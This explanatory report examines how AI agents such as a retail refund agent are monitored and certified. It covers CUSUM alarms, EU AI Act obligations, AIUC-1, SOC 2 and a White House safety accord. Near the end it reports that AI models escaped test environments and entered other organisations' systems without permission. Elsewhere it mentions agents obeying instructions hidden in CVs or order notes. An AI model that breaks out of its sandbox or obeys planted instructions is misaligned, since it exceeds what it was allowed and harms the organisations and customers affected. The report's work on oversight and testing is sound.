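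Six days may be acceptable to a large shop, but false alarms are a worse problem if the alarm sounds at the first violation. Even if the update had changed nothing, 600 logs would contain at least one violation with probability 1 − 0.999^600, or about 45 percent. If one six-day period in ten brings a real deterioration of this size, about four out of five alarms will be false, and the people who receive them will soon stop taking them seriously.

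Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but misses more bad updates:

| Violations in 600 logs that trigger the alarm | Chance of detecting the bad update | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 95% | 45% |
| 2 or more | 80% | 12% |
| 3 or more | 58% | 2% |

To detect the update 95 percent of the time with at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the certifier would need about 1,830 logs and a threshold of five violations. Collecting that many logs would take about 18 days at 100 logs a day.

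Testing logs in fixed blocks also wastes information. Two violations on either side of a boundary count toward different blocks, even if they occur an hour apart. A sequential test avoids this by updating its result after every log. Factories use one such test, CUSUM (cumulative sum), to detect when a machine drifts out of adjustment.

For the refund agent, a CUSUM score would start at zero, rise by 1 for each violation and fall by 1/400 for each clean log, but never go below zero. The step of 1/400 comes from comparing how likely each result is under the two failure rates. A violation is five times as likely at the bad rate, while a clean log is only slightly less likely, so about 400 clean logs cancel out one violation. The score therefore tends to fall back to zero at the good rate and climb at the bad rate.

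Suppose the alarm sounds when the score reaches 2. Three violations on consecutive days would trigger it, but three violations a week apart would not, because the score would return to zero between violations. The table compares this rule with the others, counting from the update and assuming that the score or block restarts at that point.

| Alarm rule | Average time to detection | Unauthorised refunds by then | Average time between false alarms |
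|---|---|---|---|
| First violation, 100 logs a day | 2 days | 50 | 10 days |
| Two violations in a six-day block, 100 logs a day | 7.5 days | 187 | 7 weeks |
| CUSUM reaches 2, 100 logs a day | 7.4 days | 184 | 6 months |
| CUSUM reaches 3, 100 logs a day | 11 days | 276 | 2.4 years |
| CUSUM reaches 5, all 5,000 logs | 9 hours | 9 or 10 | 15 months |

CUSUM detects the update as fast as the six-day blocks do, with less than a third as many false alarms. The last row shows that reading more logs helps much more than using a more sophisticated rule. But nobody can read 5,000 conversations a day, so achieving that result requires software that recognises every unauthorised refund. Software can do this reliably when the fault is a missing approval, but less reliably when it depends on what a customer meant. As in the tests before approval, a person would have to check the software's flags before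 they count towards the score.

If the certifier knows when updates happen, it can also concentrate its checks right after them. Reading 600 logs on the first day after an update, instead of spreading them over six days, gives the same 95 percent chance of seeing a violation, but about 25 unauthorised refunds go out in that time instead of 150.

### What may the certifier see, and who pays?

An unauthorised refund can occur only in a run that pays a refund, so the certifier can look for this violation in the logs of those runs alone. If they make up a fifth of the shop's runs, the bad update shows up in 1 of every 40 of these logs, and checking about 120 of them gives the same 95 percent chance of detection as checking 600 logs drawn from all runs. The certifier would still need a separate sample of refusals to find wrong ones, since they involve no payment.

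Reading fewer conversations also protects customers, because refund requests can mention addresses, illnesses and family disputes that the certifier doesn't need to see. The amended AI Act leaves EU data-protection law in force, so the shop needs a lawful basis for sharing personal data with a certifier. It can replace names with codes and let the certifier read the logs on the shop's systems. But if it removes too much, such as the return date, nobody can tell whether the refund was justified.

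The certifier, not the vendor, should choose which logs to review. Each evening, the vendor could send a numbered list of all runs with a digital fingerprint of each log, and the certifier could ask for a random selection of the logs. The payment provider's records would reveal any payments missing from the list.

At five minutes a log, the full daily sample of 100 logs would take one reviewer more than eight hours. At 40 euros an hour, this would cost about 120,000 euros a year. Sampling 20 refund runs a day would detect the update just as quickly for about 24,000 euros. The vendor normally pays for surveillance and passes the cost on to the shops.

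The vendor could pay for a year's surveillance in advance, with no refund if the certifier withdraws the certificate, so that the certifier loses no income by withdrawing it. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office may instead recover all its supervision and enforcement costs from the company responsible in cases of non-compliance, according to the July 2026 amendments on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

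### Monitoring and incident reports under the AI Act

Article 72 of the AI Act, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*, requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. Providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, in proportion to its risks, and use the data to evaluate whether the system still complies. Where relevant, they must also analyse its interactions with other AI systems, which for the refund agent could include customers' own agents asking for refunds.

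This monitoring differs from a certifier's surveillance because the provider checks its own system. It is valuable because the provider usually has the best data, but the provider also has the most to lose by admitting a problem. Each provider must base its monitoring on a written plan. The Commission originally had to set a template for these plans by February 2026. It now has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance that includes one.

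Article 73 covers serious incidents. The Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report an incident to the authorities as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for widespread infringements and critical-infrastructure disruptions. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

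The Commission published draft guidance and a template for reporting serious AI incidents in September 2025 (*European Commission's Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents (2025)*). Providers of high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises will report incidents to that office, not to a national authority.

Official and private sources give different start dates for these duties. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says incident reporting applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists Articles 72 and 73 as applying since 2 August 2026 to some of those products. The July amendments postponed the chapter that classifies systems as high-risk, but not the one that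 contains these two articles. The central bank's reading seems more workable, because a provider can hardly report on a high-risk system before the rules that classify it as high-risk apply.

The definition of a serious incident also leaves gaps. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future AI incidents may not be. Even if the refund agent were high-risk, 150 unauthorised refunds of 50 euros might not count as serious harm to property. An attack that the payment code blocked would not count either, although it could be the first sign that customers had learned to manipulate the agent. A certifier should require reports of both unauthorised refunds and blocked attacks.

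### Suspension, withdrawal and notice

Suspension makes a certificate invalid for a time, and withdrawal ends it. An alarm from the logs should lead to an investigation before any suspension or withdrawal, since CUSUM at a threshold of 2 gives a false alarm about twice a year. The investigation should start within a day or so, while the vendor restores the previous version or the shop sends refund requests to employees. If the violations are real and neither happens, the certifier should suspend the certificate. One confirmed payment of 300 euros without approval is enough for immediate suspension, because the payment code should make it impossible.

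The vendor can regain a suspended certificate by fixing the fault and passing the relevant tests again. The certifier should set a deadline for this, because otherwise the vendor could avoid an embarrassing withdrawal by leaving the certificate suspended for a year. Similarly, under Article 44 of the AI Act, a notified body that finds a system no longer meets the requirements must suspend, withdraw or restrict its certificate unless the provider corrects the problem by an appropriate deadline.

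The second retailer also has to find out that the certificate was withdrawn. A PDF of the certificate looks the same after withdrawal, and the vendor has little reason to tell its customers. A public register can solve part of this problem if each entry gives the certified version, scope, current status and past suspensions. Withdrawn certificates should stay in the register, or a vendor could make its record look clean by applying again under a new product name.

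Retailers will not check a register every morning, so the shop's software could do it for them and pass all refund requests to employees whenever the agent's status changes. The certifier should also notify every shop that uses the agent, so the vendor has to supply an up-to-date customer list. Article 20 of the AI Act similarly requires providers of high-risk systems to inform distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using a system if it no longer conforms.

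A notice should give the date the problem began as well as the date the certifier discovered it. If the update went live on 1 March and the suspension came on 9 March, the shop needs to recheck the refunds from the days in between. It may also want to recover money from the vendor for those days, and a notice that gives only the 9 March date would make that harder.

### Can automated monitoring replace periodic audits?

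Lupo and colleagues argue that audits at fixed intervals cannot keep up with agents, and that there are too few auditors. They want assurance to follow cybersecurity, where companies moved from periodic checklists to continuous monitoring of their defences, known as posture management. Their framework links each claim about a system to controls and to evidence that the controls work, so a failed control can immediately invalidate the claim that depends on it. For the refund agent, a failed fraud-screening check would change the claim about unauthorised refunds from "success" to "fail" within minutes.

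One paper compared thirteen existing frameworks and found that they lacked the automation and continuous monitoring that agents require. The paper's own framework reached the "posture-ready" level, but on a benchmark designed for the same paper. The paper also applied the framework to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, using the Australian government's AI guardrails. This shows that software can connect general requirements to specific evidence, but not that the resulting status would catch failures that a periodic audit misses.

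Such a system would be very good at noticing a changed model or a missing approval record, but poor at noticing things it has no data on, such as a second payment route that an engineer added for convenience. The vendor also usually runs the software that supplies the evidence, so a dishonest vendor could keep the status green. Lupo and colleagues' own pathway from regulation to evidence still includes an audit.

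Automated monitoring can therefore replace much of the repeated testing. This may be more useful than testing more often, such as every quarter, as the voluntary standard AIUC-1 requires. The remaining audits can then focus on what the monitoring software cannot detect, and on the software itself. For example, the certifier could plant unauthorised refunds in test accounts without warning and count how many the software detects.

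## What does the EU AI Act require a provider to establish?

The provider of a high-risk AI system will have to establish that the system meets the requirements of the AI Act before selling it in the EU. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. For the refund agent, that would be the vendor. Most providers will carry out this assessment themselves, so the usual result is a declaration in the ISO/IEC sense, not a certification. The requirements do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest.

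### Which systems are high-risk?

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The product route covers AI that is a product regulated by one of the EU's listed product laws, or a safety component of one, if that law requires a third-party assessment. AI in a surgical robot is an example. The Omnibus narrowed this route by excluding AI that serves only purposes such as convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

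The other route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives exam scoring, credit scoring and software that sorts CVs as examples.

An agent that reads job applications, ranks the applicants and recommends whom to interview is almost certainly high-risk. Annex III lists recruitment as a high-risk use, but Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk, such as one that only files applications by date. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, and ranking applicants by their skills and experience is almost certainly profiling.

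A provider that uses the exemption decides for itself that it qualifies. It must document its assessment and register the system, but the Omnibus removed the summary of the provider's reasons from the register. A job applicant could see which condition the provider relied on, but not why the provider thought it applied.

### The requirements

Article 8 requires a high-risk system to comply with Articles 9 to 15, taking into account its intended purpose and the state of the art. The table shows what this could mean for the recruitment agent.

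| Article | Requirement | Example for the recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life | Work out how the agent could reject suitable people, and test the countermeasures |
| 10 | Use suitable data and look for bias | Check that the test applications resemble those employers will receive |
| 11 | Keep technical documentation | Describe the design, the tests and the known weaknesses |
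| 12 | Log events automatically | Record each ranking and the version that produced it |
| 13 | Inform the organisations that use the system | Tell employers how accurate the agent is, and for which kinds of job |
| 14 | Allow human oversight | Let a recruiter understand, override and stop the agent |
| 15 | Be accurate, robust and secure | Resist instructions that an applicant has hidden in a CV |

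These articles contain hardly any numbers. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, but the provider chooses both. Suppose the agent recommends 30 percent of male applicants and 24 percent of female applicants for interview. The female rate is 80 percent of the male rate, so the agent would pass if the provider had set the minimum at 80 percent, but the provider would have to fix it if the minimum were 90 percent. A provider could argue that either threshold suited the agent's purpose.

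The provider also needs a quality management system under Article 17, with written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data and incident reports. Its technical documentation must be detailed enough for an authority to judge whether the system complies, and must include signed and dated test reports. Smaller companies may use a simplified form for this documentation.

Renting a language model makes the data requirement harder to meet. The provider can examine its own test applications, but it usually cannot inspect the text the model was trained on, so it depends on what the supplier agrees to disclose. Checking for bias may also require sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity. The Act allows this if it is strictly necessary and the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias.

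### How a provider assesses itself

The recruitment agent's provider must use the internal control procedure set out in *Annex VI*. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It then examines the technical documentation to judge whether the agent meets the requirements, and verifies that its development process and its plan for monitoring the agent after sale match that documentation. Nobody has to repeat a test, and the employees who wrote the documentation may also examine it.

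Next, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which states that the agent meets the requirements. Signing makes the provider responsible for compliance, under Article 47 as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The provider can start selling the agent once it has added the CE marking, in digital form if it supplies the agent online, and registered itself and the agent in an EU database.

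The CE mark on this agent would mean only that its provider had declared it compliant. If a notified body is responsible for an assessment, the body's identification number must follow the mark, so an employer can check for that number to see whether a notified body was responsible.

The employer could not insist on a number, however. Annex XIV, which the Omnibus added, lists the kinds of system for which a member state can designate notified bodies. It covers regulated products and three kinds of biometric system, but not recruitment, so no provider could get a notified body's certificate for this agent under the Act.

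### Which systems need a notified body?

The main rules are in Article 43. The European Commission's *Article 43* page still shows the wording from before the Omnibus, which changed only the paragraph on regulated products.

| System | Procedure | Who assesses conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems in Annex III, with harmonised standards or common specifications fully applied | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider prefers | The provider or a notified body |
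| Other biometric systems in Annex III | Annex VII | A notified body |
| Systems in the other seven areas of Annex III | Annex VI | The provider |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts | The procedure in the product law, with the AI requirements added | Depends on the product law |

Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. A manufacturer that adds high-risk AI keeps this option only if it also follows standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. For machinery, the Omnibus instead requires the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

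The European Commission's *Article 44* limits a notified body's certificate to four years for a system in Annex III and five years for a regulated product. The notified body can extend the certificate after a reassessment. A self-assessed system has no certificate to expire, but its provider must keep the declaration up to date.

### Harmonised standards

The difference between the first two rows of the table depends on harmonised standards. European standards organisations, including CEN and CENELEC, write these at the Commission's request. If the Commission is satisfied with a standard, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities presume that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that uses another method has to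 justify it.

Standards could therefore supply much of the detail that Articles 9 to 15 lack, but most of them are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

EN 18286, known as prEN 18286 while it was a draft, was the first standard to appear. It covers quality management systems for providers in any sector. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The presumption of conformity began on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision citing the standard (date from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026)). The other standards were still in development that month. ISO/IEC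 42001 could not serve as a substitute because the Commission's AI Office did not consider it fully aligned with the Act, as Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

EN 18286 supports a presumption of conformity with Article 17 only, so the recruitment agent's provider cannot use it to show that the agent ranks people accurately or without bias.

The missing standards will determine much of what the Act's broad terms mean in practice, so it matters who writes them and whether outsiders can follow the work. In November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards are developed.

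### A remote biometric identification system

Suppose a company sells a system that compares the faces of people entering a stadium with photographs of banned supporters. This is biometric identification, which is listed in Annex III. There are no harmonised standards yet for Articles 9 to 15, so the provider would have to have the system assessed by a notified body unless the Commission adopts common specifications instead. If the standards are available before December 2027 and the provider applies them fully, it could do the assessment itself.

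The provider chooses and pays the notified body, so the conflict of interest that affected TRUSTe remains. The provider must declare in writing that it has not made the same application to another notified body, which prevents it from applying to several at once and keeping the most favorable decision. A provider that fails can still apply to another, but notified bodies must tell one another about refusals.

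Under Annex VII of the Act, the notified body assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation, and where relevant gets full access to the training, validation and test data. It can ask for more evidence or tests, and must run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can access the model itself, including its parameters, only when all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

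The notified body still has to decide how accurate the system must be. If 50,000 people attend a match and the system wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them, it produces 50 false alarms. If five banned supporters also attend and the system recognises 90 percent of such people, it produces four or five correct alarms, so about 11 in 12 alarms are false. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on what happens after an alarm. Article 14 generally forbids anyone to act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each of them wrongly confirms one false alarm in ten, and their mistakes are independent, only one innocent visitor is stopped every two matches on average. But both people see the same blurred photograph, so their mistakes will often coincide.

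If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate that identifies the system and states any conditions of validity. If it fails, the notified body must give detailed reasons, and a provider whose training data were at fault has to retrain the system before reapplying. After approval, the provider must still sign the declaration, add the CE mark with the notified body's number and register the system. The notified body periodically audits the quality management system and may test the AI system again.

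If the provider intends the system for the police, a market surveillance authority, which normally checks products already on sale, acts as the notified body, and the provider registers the system in a non-public part of the database. The Act prohibits most real-time facial recognition by police in public places, and passing an assessment does not make a prohibited use legal.

### Notified bodies and the timetable

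Each member state has a notifying authority that assesses and designates notified bodies. In the Omnibus, the European Union cites the missing standards and the delays in setting up national conformity assessment as reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

A temporary arrangement should help with regulated products. Notified bodies that already assess medical devices, for example, may also assess the AI in them if they have shown that they meet conditions including independence and technical competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The arrangement does not apply to the stadium system, because no earlier product law covers it.

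A notified body's designation also specifies which technologies it may assess. Annex XIV places "Agentic AI" in a residual category for emerging technologies, so a notified body with experience of image recognition may need a further designation to assess a biometric agent.

As of December 2026, the main dates are:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on designating notified bodies; obligations for general-purpose models |
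| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for systems in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The original date for Annex III systems was 2 August 2026. Article 43 was not postponed, but a provider can do little with it until there are requirements to assess against.

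The exemption for older systems could delay the effect further, because it covers a type and model of system rather than each copy. If the recruitment agent's provider sells one copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to private employers without any assessment. But agents change so often that few are likely to stay exempt for long, unless authorities count very few changes as "significant changes".

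### Where would the refund agent fall?

The refund agent is probably not high-risk. It is not a safety component, and Annex III does not list refunds or customer service. The closest entry, access to essential private services, covers uses such as credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, not retail refunds.

The agent would fall into Annex III if it were extended slightly, for example to decide which customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments or to infer customers' emotions from their voices. A shop that used it to screen job applicants would itself become the provider of a high-risk system.

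The vendor does have transparency duties under Article 50. It must design the agent so that customers know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It probably also has to mark the agent's text as AI-generated in a form that software can detect. For agents already on the market in August 2026, the deadline for this marking was 2 December.

Neither duty concerns whether the agent pays the right people or respects the 200-euro limit. The vendor also cannot add a CE mark under the AI Act to reassure the second retailer, because EU law allows the mark only on products covered by legislation that provides for it.

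### General-purpose models

The language model inside the refund agent falls under separate rules for general-purpose models. Providers must document how they trained and tested the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents.

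These obligations are ongoing and don't require a conformity assessment, CE mark or certificate before release. The AI Office supervises the providers, and the Commission can ask them for information when something goes wrong. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

Providers can follow a code of practice to help show that they comply, but European Parliament Research points out that only harmonised standards bring a presumption of conformity. As of October, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for these models.

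### How much does self-assessment prove?

Critics of internal control can point out that the provider interprets the broad requirements, chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results, even though it has the most to gain from a favourable answer. In the earlier example, two providers with the same recruitment agent could reach opposite conclusions without either breaking an obvious rule. An employer who sees the CE mark learns that the provider has taken responsibility for the agent, but not how strict the provider's thresholds were.

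The usual defence starts from proportionality. Notified bodies are scarce, so requiring one for every recruitment tool could keep good products off the market for years. According to the Act's preamble, existing certifiers have experience mainly in product safety, whereas many Annex III risks concern fundamental rights. Some critics think even the present rules go too far. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) objects to "excessive demand on high-risk AI systems" and regards the Omnibus as little more than a delay.

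Proportionality is a good reason for not requiring a certificate, but it does not make a declaration stronger evidence. To argue that a declaration is good evidence, defenders of self-declaration have to rely on the consequences of declaring falsely. Market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation, the data and sometimes the source code, and can order a system off the market. The provider therefore has to make claims that someone could later check.

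The deterrent depends on how often anyone checks. Fines for breaching a provider's obligations can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. One with a turnover of 20 million euros therefore risks a fine of at most 600,000 euros. If an authority has a 2 percent chance of discovering a false declaration, the expected fine is no more than 12,000 euros, which may be less than the cost of a thorough bias test. Losing the right to sell the product could cost the company far more, but that also depends on an authority discovering the false declaration.

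Liability law works better for some AI systems than for others. The EU's revised product liability rules, due to take effect on 9 December 2026, cover software and make it easier to prove a defect if a product breached mandatory safety requirements, which could help a patient injured by a medical device. A rejected job applicant usually has no injury or damaged property to claim for, and would have to rely on discrimination or data-protection law, often without knowing how the AI agent ranked the other applicants.

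Self-assessment is therefore most convincing where failures are visible and victims can sue. Neither is true of recruitment, so the case for outside assessment is stronger there than the Act's division suggests. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to the other seven areas of Annex III, taking into account whether there are enough notified bodies and how well internal control works. It will have little direct evidence about internal control until providers start assessing their systems under the Act.

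## What do voluntary certificates and US commitments establish?

The refund agent's vendor cannot get a certificate under the EU's AI Act, so it would have to use a private scheme. In the United States, six large companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors for their most advanced models, but this promise does not cover a shop's refund agent. No law requires either kind of assessment.

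### How an agent gets an AIUC-1 certificate

AIUC-1 suits the refund agent better than a management-system certificate does because it covers how the agent behaves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. Adversis' *Navigate 51 Requirements Across 6 Principles*, an unofficial index, divides the requirements into data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Some requirements are mandatory and some are optional.

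Certification takes roughly 4 to 10 weeks, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by Fin, which sells customer-service agents. The applicant first decides which agent the certificate will cover. AIUC's team then helps the applicant fill any gaps. This can involve policies, working practices and technical changes, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Next, AIUC attacks the agent to see whether it leaks data, invents facts, misuses its tools or obeys planted instructions.

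An outside firm then audits the company's practices and documents. BSI offers such an audit of "operational controls" (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). Sensiba, another audit firm, sends its report to AIUC, which issues the certificate. The certificate lasts 12 months, as long as AIUC retests the agent at least every three months.

### What would the second retailer learn?

AIUC-1 covers several of the second retailer's concerns. Fin lists unsafe tool calls and weak escalation among the customer-service risks that AIUC-1 addresses. For the refund agent, an unsafe tool call could be issuing a 300-euro refund that no employee approved, and weak escalation could be failing to pass on a customer's report of an injury.

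The retailer would still need to see the test results, because a certificate that lists a risk but not the number of test attempts could be based on 10 attempts without a failure or on 1,000.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses what to certify, including the tools and data flows. The refund agent's vendor could submit a version that only answers questions and cannot access the payment system. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which tools and model versions the audit covered, and to look closely at the safety and society requirements, some of which a vendor can satisfy with documents alone.

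Quarterly retests improve on a single annual audit, but they miss most versions of an agent that changes often. If the vendor updates the refund agent every two weeks, it releases six or seven versions between retests, and AIUC tests only one of them. The certificate reflects the annual audit, so Zeltser recommends asking for the latest retest as well. According to Fin, AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, so two agents certified six months apart may have met different requirements.

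### AIUC's conflicts of interest

AIUC writes the requirements, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. It also accredits the auditors, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers can get accreditation from an outside body. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step, and compares it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. Vendors also choose their own AIUC-1 auditors, so the auditors have the usual incentive to please their clients.

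AIUC also helps vendors fill gaps, which creates another conflict of interest. A certifier accredited under ISO/IEC 17065 could not advise a vendor on its agent and then certify that agent. Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, says it acts only as an independent assessor and never as a consultant, but AIUC itself still advises the vendor, tests the agent and issues the certificate.

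AIUC's founders reply that they have a strong reason to be careful, because AIUC would bear losses on the agents it certifies. This is a better safeguard than TRUSTe had, but its strength depends on AIUC's share of the losses. For example, AIUC might earn 30,000 euros by certifying a weak agent whose faults add 50,000 euros a year to expected insurance claims. If AIUC pays all the claims, it loses 20,000 euros by approving the agent. If it has passed 80 percent of the risk to other insurers, the extra claims cost it only 10,000 euros and approval is profitable. If the vendor buys no insurance, AIUC has no claims to pay.

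An insurer can also deal with a bad risk by charging more for it, so AIUC could make money on an agent that often pays the wrong people if the premium were high enough. The second retailer needs AIUC to refuse that agent a certificate however high the premium. Insurance therefore gives AIUC a good reason to measure risk accurately, but a weaker reason to be strict about which agents pass.

### SOC 2 and the accountants

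Zeltser reports that AIUC-1 is presented as "SOC 2 for AI agents". SOC 2 is an examination of the controls that a service company, such as a software vendor, uses to protect its systems and its customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for this examination.

In a SOC 2 examination, the company describes its system and controls, and an independent accountant checks them against the AICPA's criteria. The security criteria always apply, and the company decides whether to include availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often 6 to 12 months, and describes the accountant's tests and any failures.

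A SOC 2 examination produces a report containing an accountant's opinion on whether the company's controls met the criteria. Accountants call this attestation. A favourable opinion resembles a certification decision, but nobody issues a certificate that stays valid for a set time, monitors the company afterwards or suspends its approval. Companies also choose their own controls, so a reader has to study the report to judge whether they are adequate. An accountant might also find that 3 of 40 former employees kept their passwords for too long and still give a favourable opinion on the controls as a whole. A customer who asks only whether the vendor "has SOC 2" would not learn about those three cases.

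For the refund agent, a SOC 2 report could show that only two engineers can change the payment code, but it would not normally show whether the agent obeys a false instruction in an order note. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering on 19 October 2026 that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. The two organizations describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents.

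The combination makes sense because the accountant can examine the vendor's controls while AIUC tests the agent, but it doesn't resolve AIUC's conflicts of interest. A SOC 2 examination of the vendor doesn't check whether AIUC's own tests were hard enough, and buyers who see the AICPA's name may assume that somebody has checked. It would be more reassuring if another laboratory repeated some of the tests. The accountants' work has a weakness too, since Zeltser warns that audit firms have threatened SOC 2's credibility by promising "fast and easy" examinations.

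### IEEE CertifAIEd

*IEEE CertifAIEd*, a programme run by the standards association of IEEE, a professional body for engineers, covers ethical criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy in AI. These criteria would suit the recruitment agent better than the refund agent, because rejected applicants care a great deal about bias and explanations. The second retailer would learn less from them about payment limits or hidden instructions.

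The programme serves both individuals and organisations. A professional certificate shows that a person knows how to apply the criteria, not that the products they work on meet them. If the refund agent's vendor advertises that it is "IEEE certified", the retailer should ask whether the certificate covers the agent or one of the vendor's employees.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now uses for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The American Presidency Project, an online archive, keeps a copy of the accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

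- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who also assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them

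The commitment on hacking followed several incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar failures.

The accord is voluntary. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" but nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump also argued that it is very hard for outsiders to examine models this complex. That difficulty is a good reason to give auditors time and access rather than rely on the companies to police themselves.

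In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) regards the accord as a positive step in many ways, though one that leaves questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks.

Existing law might provide some enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission took action against TRUSTe for skipping recertifications it had promised, and it could conceivably treat a false public claim about an outside audit in the same way. But a company that truthfully reported a weak audit would face little risk of such action.

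The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December, the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Under these deadlines, which are also voluntary, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting.

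### What the accord leaves undefined

The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so some may sign a contract before anyone knows what the auditor will check. The standards are also internal, so an auditor could find that a company follows all its own rules and still have no basis for saying that the rules are strict enough. ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar problem, because an organisation chooses which risks to accept.

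The accord does not define who is qualified to audit or what makes an auditor independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai also wants auditors to disclose their business relationships and undergo independent quality review. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells such audits, so it could profit from rules that favour accredited assessors. But the gap is real, because nothing in the accord clearly stops a company from hiring an auditor that helped design its controls.

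Eleven days before the signing, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations had published more specific proposals for independence in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. Under its conditions, the companies may not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on its findings. The evaluator must also have full editorial control. The letter also calls for companies to use several evaluators and let them explain where they disagree, which would make it harder for a company to rely on one favourable opinion.

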